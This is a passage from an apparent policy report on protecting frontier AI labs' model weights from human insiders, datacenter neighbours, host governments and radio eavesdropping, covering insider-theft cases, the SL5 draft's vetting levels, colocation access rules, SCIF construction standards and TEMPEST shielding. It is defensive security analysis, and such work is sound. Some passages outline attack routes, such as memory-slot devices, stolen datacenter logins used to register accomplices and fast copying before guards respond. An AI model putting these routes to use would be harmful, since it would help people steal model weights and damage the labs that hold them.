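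On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area company, received a longer sentence of 46 months for stealing missile-detection technology, according to the Department of Justice.

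Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the files to anyone, so the harm to Google is uncertain. The case is more worrying as a test of security. Chhabria's ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Ding got 14,000 pages out of one of the world's best-resourced technology companies. He also advertised the result on a stage, which a trained spy would probably not have done.

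### Jack Teixeira's clearance

Google had not put Ding through anything like the vetting for a government security clearance. Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a top secret clearance. He worked inside a secure facility on Cape Cod, where he looked after computer networks for an intelligence unit.

In 2022 Teixeira began sharing classified information with an online group on the chat service Discord. At first he typed out the text of documents. Later he took papers home and posted photographs of them. A member of the group told the FBI that Teixeira made the change because he was afraid colleagues would catch him copying text at work. Phone bans in such facilities don't stop someone from walking out with paper. Journalists reported the leak in April 2023, and the FBI arrested him a week later. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced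 him to 15 years in prison.

Clearance investigators look for debts, foreign ties and other things a spy could exploit. Teixeira was an American from a military family who apparently wanted to impress his friends. He got his clearance despite warning signs of a different kind. His school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons and racial threats, and the local police had refused him a firearms permit.

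The warnings at work were much clearer. The Air Force's inspector general found in December 2023 that supervisors had caught Teixeira taking notes on classified material and had twice told him to stop looking at intelligence he didn't need, then saw him doing it again. Some deliberately kept what they knew from security officials, and the Air Force disciplined 15 people. The inspector general also found that night-shift staff worked alone for hours and that nobody monitored what they printed.

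These failures happened under rules intended to prevent them. For more than a decade, Executive Order 13587, the first item in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), had required US agencies with classified networks to run insider-threat programmes. Such programmes include monitoring what employees do on classified computers. In Teixeira's unit, a printer that recorded every job and a second person on the night shift would probably have done more to prevent the leak than another background check.

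### People who never log in

Ding and Teixeira had accounts on the systems they copied from. A datacenter also depends on people who have no account but can physically reach the equipment or the rooms around it.

Technicians can open servers and connect maintenance laptops, so their normal work would provide cover for most of the hardware attacks researchers have demonstrated. The mechanic in the Stuxnet operation is the best-known example of someone misusing this kind of access. Contractors can also cause leaks through carelessness. In 2022 US regulators fined Morgan Stanley $35 million after the bank had hired a moving company to dispose of old equipment, even though the company had no experience of destroying data. Some of the equipment ended up on an auction site with customer data still on the drives.

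**Guards** carry keys, watch the cameras and know when a building is empty. Bryan Underwood, an American guard with a top-secret clearance, was assigned to protect a US consulate under construction in Guangzhou from Chinese spies. He tried to sell photographs of the building, and access to it, to China's security ministry. In 2013 a US judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. In 2023 a British court sentenced David Smith, a guard at the British embassy in Berlin, to more than 13 years for spying for Russia. He had collected documents and filmed inside the building.

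**Cleaners** usually can't enter a server hall unsupervised, but they see desks, whiteboards, waste bins and unattended laptops. In 2021 a man who cleaned the home of Israel's defence minister, Benny Gantz, offered to plant malware on the minister's computer for hackers linked to Iran. He had a criminal record that included bank robbery, so even a basic background check should have kept him out.

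**Builders** have access to wall interiors and cable routes before a site has its full security. The United States halted work on its new Moscow embassy in 1985 because Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in the concrete. Finding such devices is much harder than searching people at a gate. A datacenter that keeps adding halls has builders on site for years.

Vendors include engineers who repair accelerators and companies that maintain the cooling systems. Their laptops and remote connections may pose a greater risk than their physical presence. Attackers got into Target's network, for example, through its heating contractor.

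There is little public evidence on facility staff, and most of it comes from embassies and other government targets. It shows that these staff can do serious damage, but gives little indication of how often anyone tries to recruit them at datacenters. Underwood, Smith and the Israeli cleaner all approached the foreign side themselves. This may mean that volunteers are more common than recruits, or only that they are easier to catch. Bribery, which RAND's experts rated highly, may also be easier with a night-shift guard, who usually earns far less than an AI researcher.

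### The SL5 Task Force's Sensitivity Levels

The SL5 draft standard tries to control insiders through five Sensitivity Levels, which depend on a person's access to protected models and critical infrastructure. They range from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this system the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances. The US government has three levels for national security jobs and assigns them by the damage that someone in the job could do, according to eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*.

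| Level | Screening and monitoring | Obligations, added at each step |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Notice of travel, acceptance that some actions need two people |
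| SenL-5 | The same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on isolated systems | Special rules for weight custodians, restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long form for US security clearance applicants. The government's version covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, money and drug use. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens people who move to a more sensitive job or whose behaviour raises an alarm.

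Whether periodic screening could have caught Ding depended heavily on its timing. If Google had screened him when he started work in May 2019 and every 18 months after that, one check would have fallen in May 2022, just before Rongshu's offer, and the next in November 2023, half a year after the main uploads ended. With a 13-month cycle, a check would have fallen in August 2022, when he had already accepted the job. That check would have caught him only if he had admitted this or the screeners had learned of it from someone in Beijing.

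Physical access is much stricter. Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone, the draft's name for its hardened areas, without an escort. Everyone else, including vendors and people at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort at all times, and the lab must log what they do. The draft also requires two authorised people to be present, a rule called two-person integrity. Similarly, two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must approve sensitive operations on the weights or their keys. The lab can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

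An invented example shows the benefit of requiring a second person. Suppose 50 people have access and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being willing to steal. The chance that at least one is willing is 39 per cent, but the chance that at least two are is only 9 per cent, and those two would still have to find each other and work together. In practice these chances are not independent, because friends may share a grievance and a recruiter who has one employee can use that person to approach another. Ding's former intern apparently helped deceive Google as a favour. The NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues adopt recommends rotating the pairs, which makes collusion harder.

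The second person also needs technical training, because a guard who watches a technician replace memory may not recognise a device hidden in the slot. Keeping two such people available around the clock takes at least nine employees on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays and illness. Hardware in large clusters fails so often that a lab might need many such pairs. It would have to either promote technicians to SenL-5, which increases the number of people with the most sensitive access, or have its weight custodians spend their days escorting repairs.

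### Limits of private vetting

A government investigator can check police and intelligence records that a private employer can't see. The Private SF-86 relies on sources that a company may lawfully use, so a lab might never learn that an applicant had met a foreign intelligence officer, even if the government knew. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from giving their staff lie-detector tests, although many scientists doubt that the tests work. Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is inherently limited and leave open whether labs will need classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. ClearanceJobs describes a provision in a congressional intelligence bill that would require the government to write an AI security playbook, including measures against insiders. Government help would fill a gap in the records available to labs, but it would not have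 identified Teixeira's motive.

Monitoring staff after hiring them raises legal problems, particularly in California, where several frontier labs are based. The state regulates background reports on a person's character and gives employees rights over the data their employer collects. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which can affect even a badge reader upgrade. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in both states as an open question. The restrictions on people who leave a SenL-5 job could also cause legal trouble, because California refuses to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. A lab can still hold former staff to confidentiality, though knowledge is harder to protect than documents, as Ding told Rongshu's chairman.

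People who have lived abroad are harder to screen. Their past addresses, employers and police records may be in a country where officials won't answer questions, or where a lab can't trust the answers. The draft has no settled standard for screening non-US citizens or staff in foreign offices. Labs would lose many of their researchers if they excluded these people, and US law forbids most employers from discriminating by national origin or, in many cases, by citizenship.

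People of Chinese origin have good reason to fear unfair treatment. The Justice Department's China Initiative brought a series of mostly failed cases against academics of Chinese origin before the Biden administration ended it in 2022. In Ding's case, Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the charges if a different country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, Law360 reports.

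Even careful screening will mostly flag innocent people, because spies are rare. In a lab with 1,000 employees, one of them a spy, a check that catches 80 per cent of spies but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else would flag about 50 innocent people and have a one-in-five chance of missing the spy. If the check gave extra weight to foreign relatives or travel, most of those 50 would be immigrants. A lab can reduce the harm by treating a flag as a reason to look further and by giving employees a right of appeal. It can also rely more on controls that apply to everyone, such as searches of upload logs, which would have exposed Ding whatever his nationality.

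## Datacenters shared with other tenants

In a rented datacenter, other companies' employees may work a few metres from a lab's servers, however carefully the lab vets its own staff. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that American and Chinese companies are leasing space under the same roof. They argue that a spy there could plant a device near a rival's servers or tamper with the hardware without needing to hack anything. Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Feldman is a law student who built AI tools for several federal agencies. Their article appeared on the national security site Lawfare.

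Colocation means renting space, power and cooling in a datacenter that other customers also use. Shah and Feldman write that it accounts for more than 90 per cent of the world's public datacenters and roughly a fifth of global computing capacity. The second figure matters more here because it implies that most computing happens in buildings that companies don't share in this way.

Shah and Feldman say that landlords rarely advertise who else rents space on a floor, which would make shared sites hard to count. They don't give the number of shared sites, name any building or pair of tenants, or describe a case of a tenant spying on a neighbour.

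In 2023 the security firm Resecurity reported that hackers had obtained customer logins for two of Asia's largest datacenter operators, GDS of Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres of Singapore. According to The Columbian's *Hackers scored data center logins for some of the world's biggest corporations*, the affected customers included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft as well as Alibaba and Huawei. American and Chinese companies therefore both rented from these two operators, but the list doesn't show whether any of them shared a building.

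### Who controls a rented cage

A colocation customer can rent one cabinet, a fenced cage that holds many cabinets, or a whole hall. The customer usually owns the servers, while the operator runs the power and cooling and employs the guards. The operator also installs cross-connects, the cables that link one customer's equipment to another's or to a telecoms carrier's. Many of these cables run through a shared space called a meet-me room.

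Equinix, one of the largest operators, publishes many of its rules. By default, it controls the lock on a private cage and keeps a camera inside, pointed at the door. Customers can ask to install their own locks and cameras, but Equinix has to approve them and keeps the right to enter in an emergency. It also offers a two-person rule as a custom order, under which the door opens only if two authorised people present their credentials within a set time. The rule covers only entry, so one person could leave immediately and the other could keep working alone.

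Customers often have nobody on site, so they hire the operator's technicians to do repairs. Equinix's *About Smart Hands* describes a 24-hour service whose staff can replace drives and memory, photograph equipment, note serial numbers and bring deliveries from the loading dock to the cage. A technician with a repair ticket can therefore have authorized access to the memory slots through which researchers defeated confidential computing.

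### Getting into an Equinix datacenter

Visitors to Equinix datacenters show government identification and need at least two forms of authentication, such as a card and a biometric scan, according to Equinix's *Platform Security*. Guards may search bags where the law allows. Anyone taking out equipment they didn't bring in that day normally needs a ticket listing it, although a customer's administrator can exempt trusted people. Equinix also has testers try to break in without warning the site's staff.

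Equinix's *Entering and Exiting an IBX* (an IBX is one of its datacenters) bans weapons, alcohol, magnets, electromagnetic devices and hazardous materials. The published list doesn't include phones, laptops or USB drives, and visitors can check in with a phone app. These rules suit a business whose customers come to repair their own computers, but they would do little to stop someone from bringing in a recording device.

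Other operators set different rules. EdgeConneX offers guests Wi-Fi and lets them photograph their own equipment, while EdgeCore's *Rules and Regulations* forbid customers to run their own wireless access points.

Customers largely decide who may visit them. Under Equinix's *Visiting an IBX*, a badge holder with the right permission can have up to five guests signed in at a time. The guests must show identification and stay with their host, and their badges don't open any doors. The identification check establishes a guest's name, but Equinix has to rely on the customer's judgment about why the guest is there. A tenant working for an intelligence service could bring in five specialists as ordinary guests.

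### What a neighbour could see or reach

A neighbouring tenant can learn some things just by looking, such as the size of a lab's cage and how often new servers arrive. Anything more takes equipment, access or help from someone else. In the table, "documented" means that a public report describes someone using the method at a working datacenter, even if that person wasn't a tenant.

| What a neighbour might do | Evidence | What is known |
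|---|---|---|
| Use stolen logins to enter customers' accounts or view cameras | Documented | Hackers did both after the thefts in Asia |
| Steal servers by force | Documented | Burglars overpowered a guard in Chicago in 2007 |
| Pick up radio emissions from chips | Shown in a laboratory | Researchers identified model architectures from a few metres away but found only traces of weights |
| Put a device in a memory slot | Shown in a laboratory | The attacker has to get into the cage and control the server's software |
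| Read data from another customer on the same machine | Shown in a laboratory | This affects cloud customers who share a server, not tenants with their own |
| Plant a bug or swap a part in the next cage | Only argued | Shah and Feldman describe the opportunity but give no case |
| Tap a cross-connect | Only argued | Encryption would hide the contents |
| Disrupt shared power or cooling | Only argued | Shah and Feldman warn of flaws in cooling and management systems |

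Being a tenant gives an attacker a good reason to be in the building, night after night, with tools and electronic equipment. That would help with every attack in the table that needs someone nearby. However, neither of the documented attacks required the attacker to be a tenant, and nobody has publicly shown a tenant using this access to carry one out.

Stolen logins like those in the Asian thefts might also help someone physically enter a datacenter. The hackers logged into the accounts of at least five customers, including China's main foreign exchange and debt trading platform, and CPO Magazine reports that they accessed security cameras. Both operators said the stolen logins posed no risk to clients' IT systems or data. But at Equinix, for example, customers use a similar website to decide who may enter. Someone who stole an administrator's login there might be able to register an accomplice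 under the accomplice's real name, and the accomplice would then pass the identity check at the door. There is no public report of anyone doing this.

### The mine next to a missile base

Shah and Feldman open with a case where the US government did act against a military base's neighbour. In June 2022 MineOne, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, bought 12 acres in Cheyenne, Wyoming, within a mile of Warren Air Force Base, which has nuclear missiles. It built a cryptocurrency mine there, a site full of specialised computers that earn digital currency. The mine had no other tenants, so this was not a case of colocation.

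However, it was next door to a Microsoft datacenter that supported the Pentagon. In August 2022, Microsoft's security team warned the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases, that the location could let China "pursue full-spectrum intelligence collection operations", as The Japan Times (2023) reported.

President Biden's order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads* (Federal Register, 2024), came 21 months after that warning and gave MineOne 90 days to remove its equipment and 120 days to sell the land. The order cites the site's closeness to the base and foreign-made equipment "potentially capable of facilitating surveillance and espionage activities", but does not mention Microsoft's datacenter. CFIUS had decided that it couldn't negotiate safeguards it could verify and enforce.

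The government published no evidence that anyone had used the mine for spying. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in July 2024 whether the mine's equipment could have been used that way, Treasury official Paul Rosen said he was limited in what he could say about the case and spoke of "a generalized concern", according to a transcript from Senator Warren's office (2024). More than a year later, The Wire China's *China Hawks Dig In to Bitcoin Mining* (2025) found little evidence that Chinese involvement in American mines could be used for spying. The threat from the mine has been argued but not publicly demonstrated, though secret evidence may exist.

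The American mining company CleanSpark bought the operation for $18.75 million. It planned to install Antminer computers, according to TheEnergyMag's *CleanSpark Acquires 75MW Cheyenne Bitcoin Mining Sites* (2024). Bitmain, a Beijing company, makes Antminers, so there was probably still Chinese hardware in the neighbourhood after the Chinese owner sold.

### Rules for owners and rules for tenants

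Biden's order was the first to use powers over real estate that CFIUS gained in 2018, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Biden Issues Order Requiring Chinese Owner to Divest Cryptocurrency Mining Facility* (2024). Those powers cover property near certain sensitive sites, such as military bases, so they wouldn't normally apply to a Chinese company that rents a datacenter cage next to an AI lab's.

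Shah and Feldman suggest using CFIUS to block foreign ownership of datacenters, and Commerce Department powers to keep adversaries' equipment out of them. Commerce drafted limits on Chinese equipment for US datacenters, but the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026. Two earlier efforts have also been effectively abandoned. A 2024 proposal would have made cloud providers verify the identity of customers training AI models. A January 2025 rule restricted where companies could store model weights and required them to keep the weights on separate servers from other companies' data.

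In April 2026 the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, voted to advance proposals that could stop China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from running datacenters in the United States, according to TelecomTV's *FCC votes for further crackdown on Chinese telcos and tech*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026) explains that American carriers might also have to stop connecting to datacenters that such companies own. The proposals are aimed at telecoms companies, so they would do little about other Chinese businesses that rent datacenter space from an American landlord.

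Shah and Feldman also propose minimum standards for entry, staff screening and hardware inspection at datacenters with sensitive AI projects. These standards would do more to address the risk from other tenants. For sites abroad, where US regulators have no jurisdiction, they want the government to support secure datacenter hubs, and they want labs to find out who the other tenants are.

Labs may struggle to find out who the other tenants are. Equinix doesn't reveal where any customer's cage is, and it restricts photography partly to keep customers anonymous. This secrecy also makes it harder for a spy to find a lab's servers. A lab could instead ask for a contract that bars certain kinds of company from its hall and lets the lab leave if the landlord breaks that term.

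### Host governments and local staff

A lab that uses a datacenter in another country also has to consider the host government. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) sets out the questions for a nine-month research project, with funding from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. It warns of theft, sabotage, physical attack and dependence on the host country. It also notes that even a close ally may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates.

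A government with such powers could order the landlord to open a cage, and perhaps order the landlord's technicians to keep quiet about it. Brookings mentions insider threats but says little about local employees. Shah and Feldman are more worried about them, because short-term local contractors often do routine maintenance. A host government could also pressure these people or their families. Neither article cites a case in which this led to the theft of a model.

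Brookings asks which kinds of work could safely go to which countries. Training can happen almost anywhere, but users get faster answers when inference happens near them, so labs have a commercial reason to run finished models abroad. The inference servers need the finished weights, so a model could be stolen from them even if it was trained at home. A lab could offer only its less capable models from riskier countries, though its customers would get somewhat worse service.

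Physical attack is the best-documented danger. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon datacenters, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. The strikes damaged the structures and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. The attack disrupted services from banking to consumer apps. In May 2025, the United States had agreed to let frontier AI datacenters be built in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings notes that no agreement with a host country can guarantee the physical safety of such sites, though it doesn't conclude that they are unacceptable.

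### How much cages, encryption and whole buildings solve

Labs can already avoid much of the risk from neighbours. The largest training runs tend to fill entire halls or buildings, so Shah and Feldman's scenario, in which a company trains its most advanced model one rack away from a Chinese tenant, is unlikely at the biggest labs. Sharing space that closely is more plausible for a smaller developer, or for inference servers in a city where a lab needs only a few cabinets.

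Large companies can also add their own security inside someone else's building. Google Cloud says that where Google puts servers in third-party datacenters, it adds its own biometric checks, cameras, metal detectors and network connections to the operator's. That comes much closer to RAND's SL3 than an ordinary cage does, because SL3 doesn't allow the landlord to handle the guarding. It could also support SL4's phone ban, which would be hard to enforce in a hall where other tenants carry phones.

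Encryption can hide traffic on cross-connects from a neighbour, though Equinix leaves customers to set it up on its network service. Encryption still leaves weights partly exposed while they are in use, and a cage doesn't keep out technicians the customer has asked to repair its servers. Even a building with one tenant usually has a landlord, contractors and a local government. Shah and Feldman warn about both neighbouring companies and maintenance staff, and Brookings warns about host countries. These precautions therefore protect much better against neighbouring companies than against the other two threats.

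Security measures also depend on a lab's bargaining power. Shah and Feldman describe vacancies near zero for the third year in a row, and *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (Cawley, 2026) reported in late November that vacancies were still shrinking. Google can insist on its own guards and metal detectors, but a startup that needs 20 cabinets in Singapore next month may have to accept the landlord's.

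## The US rules for secure government rooms (SCIFs)

US intelligence agencies and their contractors often handle secrets in office buildings shared with other tenants. They keep this work inside a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF, a room or building that the government has accredited for its most sensitive intelligence. Agencies divide this intelligence into compartments, and even someone with a top-secret clearance may see only the compartments an agency has admitted them to.

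The basic rule is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), known as ICD 705. It set uniform requirements so that agencies could use each other's rooms. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the practical details in more than a hundred pages, including requirements for door hinges and desk telephones.

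### Accreditation

To get a SCIF accredited, a company needs a sponsor in the US government, usually through a contract, to show that it needs classified information, according to Adamo Security's vendor guide *An overview of what’s required for the construction of a SCIF*. A frontier lab that holds only its own secrets can build a room to the same standard but can't get it accredited.

An accrediting official approves the design and a construction security plan before the company hires a builder. The official considers who might attack the room, how they could do it, how likely that is and how much harm the loss would do. Under the specifications, it is critical to identify who else occupies the same building and neighbouring ones. Tenants of shared datacenters struggle to get this information.

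The official can accept an unusual construction method if it protects the room at least as well as the standard one. An agency that wants to exceed the standard needs a waiver, probably because rooms built to different rules would be harder to share. The specifications also warn that prefabricated SCIFs may not be ready for accreditation, even if their manufacturers say they are.

US companies should do the building work, preferably with US citizens. The site's security manager inspects the work regularly and can add identity checks, vehicle inspections and random searches. If the company is renovating a SCIF already in use, barriers keep the builders away from the people working there and stop them from seeing the screens. An AI datacenter that adds halls during a training run would need similar barriers.

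### Walls, alarms and response times

The requirements depend heavily on how staff store classified material when they stop work. In closed storage, they lock everything in government-approved safes, while in open storage, material can stay out in the room. A server that holds model weights around the clock is closer to open storage, because staff can't lock it in a safe at night.

| Type of SCIF in the US | Suggested wall | Longest response to an alarm |
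|---|---|---|
| Closed storage | Standard | 15 minutes |
| Open storage with security in depth | Standard | 15 minutes |
| Open storage without it | Reinforced with steel mesh or plywood | 5 minutes |

Security in depth means that at least one layer of protection outside the SCIF raises the chance of detecting an intruder before they reach the room. This layer can be a fence with controlled gates, a building with its own access controls, alarmed offices around the room, or a guarded compound such as a military base.

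The standard wall has three layers of plasterboard on metal or wooden studs, with sound insulation in between. It must run from the true floor to the true ceiling, because a wall that stopped at a false ceiling would leave a gap for sound or a climber. In a datacenter, a wall that stopped at a raised floor would leave a similar gap below. In the reinforced versions, builders fix steel mesh to the studs every six inches or add half-inch plywood. Under the rules for sites abroad, these walls count as five minutes of protection against forced entry, which matches the five-minute response.

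A server hall inside a fenced compound could therefore qualify with plasterboard walls and guards who arrive within 15 minutes. That response time may be enough for documents, but in 15 minutes an intruder could copy 900 gigabytes to a portable drive that writes a gigabyte per second, and the TEE.fail attack on server memory takes three minutes. A lab that adopted the SCIF rules would have good reason to choose the shorter response time even where it has security in depth.

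The walls also need a sound transmission class of at least 45 to keep conversations private. At that rating, someone outside can faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. Rooms with loudspeakers or video conferences need a rating of 50. Testers check this with a loudspeaker six feet from the wall. If a room falls short, its owner can play masking noise near the doors, vents and windows. These measures protect only against accidental overhearing, as the specifications explicitly exclude deliberate interception with technical equipment.

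Each SCIF has a single main door with an approved combination lock for when the room is empty. Emergency exits can't be opened from the outside and have alarms that are always on. During working hours, an automatic entry system must check two of three things: a badge, a PIN and a biometric such as a fingerprint. It may let in no more than one unauthorised person in ten thousand and turn away no more than one authorised person in a thousand.

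Windows must not open, and those within 18 feet of the ground need alarms and protection against forced entry. An air duct with an opening larger than 96 square inches, about the size of a large dinner plate, needs steel bars or a grille unless the opening is less than six inches across in one direction. Inspectors must be able to look inside the duct to check that nobody has cut the bars.

A SCIF can also contain smaller compartmented areas, which separate people who are allowed in the SCIF but aren't all cleared for the same secrets. One type is only for viewing material on screens, another also allows discussions, and a third allows storage. A lab could use such areas to keep a secret training method within one team without giving that team its own building.

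### Which devices can come in

The specifications sort portable electronic devices by what they can do. Their list of risky features includes cameras, microphones, radio transmitters, data storage and USB connections.

| Risk | What puts a device in this class | Examples | Conditions for entry in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | It can't record or transmit | Calculators, receive-only pagers and radios | Official approval |
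| Medium | It can record or transmit, but someone can physically disable this | Voice-only mobile phones, tablets | Changes that reduce the risk to low |
| High | It is difficult or impossible to make safe | Smartphones, cameras, most Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices | Official business, a government or contractor's device, and changes that reduce the risk to low |

In practice, people leave personal smartphones outside SCIFs. Smartwatches and camera glasses normally fall into the high-risk class too, because they use Bluetooth. Nobody may process classified intelligence on a personal device. Outside the United States, the rules ban all personal devices from SCIFs, and a device left unattended abroad can never go back into one.

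The rules make specific officials responsible for the remaining risk. The head of each agency decides whether to have a programme for admitting risky devices. After a risk assessment, the accrediting official decides whether to admit each device, and a TEMPEST specialist must help review any that transmit by radio. For SCIFs abroad, the agency head must sign a waiver stating the need, the period and the remaining risk. An approval doesn't bind other agencies, so one agency may refuse a tablet that another allows.

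Anyone who brings in a medium- or high-risk device must agree that the government can seize it and examine its contents without paying for any damage. Agencies can also label approved devices so that colleagues notice unlabeled ones. A lab could label its approved repair laptops at little cost.

Telephones already in the room can also be a threat, because some desk phones pass on sound from the room even when nobody has lifted the handset. The specifications treat any phone outside an approved list as having this flaw until specialists have tested it. They also ban speakerphones on unclassified lines, with some exceptions, because a speakerphone could pick up a secret conversation elsewhere in the room.

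The risk classes date back at least to 2005, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence replaced an older annex on electronic equipment with rules that sorted devices by how vulnerable they made a room. A sample table, *Portable Electronic Device (PED) Mitigation*, showed how an agency could list the devices it allowed and the changes they needed. Under the sample rules, staff could bring in CD players unchanged. For some other devices, they could cover an infrared port with metal tape, disable a microphone's wiring or take the battery out of a simple mobile phone. MP3 players and radio transmitters had to stay outside. Such a table is easy for a guard to use but goes out of date quickly. Few people now carry a phone with a removable battery, for example. The current specifications keep the classes but don't include a sample table. Agencies that admit riskier devices still have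 to write their own lists, with the permitted uses, the necessary changes and the remaining risk.

### Medical devices

Hearing aids, insulin pumps and heart monitors often contain Bluetooth transmitters, which would normally put them in the high-risk class. According to the Federation of American Scientists, these devices have had their own directive since April 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Electronic Medical Devices* (ICD 124). The directive requires agencies to make every reasonable effort to allow them.

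The directive covers devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved or cleared and that can collect, store, send or receive data. Fitness trackers don't qualify, though an agency may allow one on a doctor's written recommendation. The user must get approval before bringing the device in, and again if its capabilities change.

At least two officials review each request, one from security and one who knows about accessibility. They consider what the device can do and the effect on the user. They must answer within 30 days, or sooner if the need is urgent. An approval normally lasts at least a year. If some risk remains, the agency head or a deputy can accept it in writing and must tell any other agency that shares the room.

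A refusal must explain the reasons in terms a non-technical person can understand. The user can appeal once, to someone whose office had no part in the first decision, and gets an answer within 15 days. Agencies should accept each other's approvals as far as practical, though this doesn't apply to approvals for ordinary devices.

This directive's future is less certain than ICD 705's. The directive puts the intelligence community's head of diversity and accessibility in charge, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the government to close its diversity offices. In April 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included both directives, with a notice that all such policies were under review.

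### TEMPEST, and red and black wiring

During the Second World War, Bell Labs made encryption equipment for the US Army and Navy. When engineers there tested a teletypewriter, an oscilloscope some distance away reacted, and they found they could read the unencrypted message from the oscilloscope's signal. *Background on TEMPEST* (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), a Congressional Research Service memo that Senator Ron Wyden published, describes the discovery. Interest in the problem faded after the war but revived in the 1960s, when US officers noticed microphones and antennas in or near sensitive government buildings.

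The teletypewriter's signal escaped through the air, but signals can also escape through wires. Engineers call wiring red if it carries readable secrets, and black if it carries only encrypted or harmless signals. If a red and a black cable run side by side, the changing current in the red cable can create a faint copy of its signal in the black one, which may then carry the secret out of the building. Installers therefore keep the two apart, often in separate metal conduits, and put filters on lines that leave the protected area.

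In an AI datacenter, cables that carry unencrypted weights between accelerators would be red. Encrypted links to other sites and the control lines for the cooling plant would be black. Optical fibre makes it easier to keep red and black lines separate because it carries light and so doesn't pick up stray electrical signals.

Jaikaran and Benson list four ways the US government has defended against TEMPEST attacks: keeping equipment hundreds of feet from potential listeners, shielding it, running many devices at once to hide any one signal, and filtering the signals. They note that large datacenters get some of this protection incidentally, because thousands of machines run together in isolated, hardened buildings. This is plausible, but no one has yet measured how much the noise helps.

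### How distance and neighbours change the requirements

Only some SCIFs need radio shielding. A TEMPEST specialist reviews the building plans and considers the inspectable space, the area around the equipment where a spy couldn't set up a receiver without risking its discovery and removal. If the equipment's signals would be too strong at the edge of this space, the specialist calls for shielding.

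In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver 100 metres away picks up about a ten-thousandth of the power it would pick up at one metre. A computer might therefore need a metal enclosure in a city office, where a stranger can rent the room next door, but no shielding in the middle of a large military base. Similarly, a lab might need less shielding at a remote campus than at its downtown headquarters.

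The specifications advise that a SCIF may need extra security measures if it is near the diplomatic mission of a country with strong technical spying capabilities. For SCIFs abroad, officials consult a classified State Department list that rates the threat in each location. Where the threat is rated highest, agencies should avoid open storage. Only Americans with top-secret clearances may close up the walls and finish the room in these locations, because walls are a good place to hide a listening device.

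### What 100 decibels of shielding means

The National Security Agency's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), or NSA 94-106, describes a room that blocks radio signals far more thoroughly than an ordinary SCIF does. It measures the reduction in decibels, a logarithmic scale:

decibels = 10 × log₁₀(power without the shield ÷ power with it)

At 100 decibels, the shield cuts the power by a factor of ten billion. Power varies with the square of the field strength, so the field is weaker by a factor of 100,000. To get the same reduction from distance alone, a listener one metre away would have to move back to 100 kilometres.

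In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* explains that NSA 94-106 requires 100 decibels of shielding at 10 gigahertz, which takes a six-sided shielded enclosure. The ICD 705 specifications suggest a layer of foil in the walls if the TEMPEST specialist recommends it. Foil in four walls leaves the floor and ceiling open, and even if the specialist adds foil there, the design won't meet the NSA standard without substantial changes. Part 1, *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, describes growing confusion in the industry about these requirements. A lab that asks a builder for "a SCIF" may therefore get much less shielding than it expects.

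### Why doors, pipes and cables are the weak points

A continuous sheet of metal blocks radio signals well, but people, air, water and electricity have to get through it. Interference Technology's *RFI Shielding Principles* (2015) describes a shielded room as a system in which doors, filters, vents and pipe entries have to work together. If the walls weaken a signal by 100 decibels but a door seal weakens it by only 40, the seal lets through a million times more power than an equally exposed part of the wall. The NSA specification therefore rates the whole room by its worst test result.

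The metal of a shielded door has to touch the metal of its frame all the way round. Builders usually line the edge with springy metal fingers, which bend, break and collect dirt with use. Opening the door leaves a gap in the shield. A lobby with a shielded door at each end prevents this, as long as both doors are never open at once.

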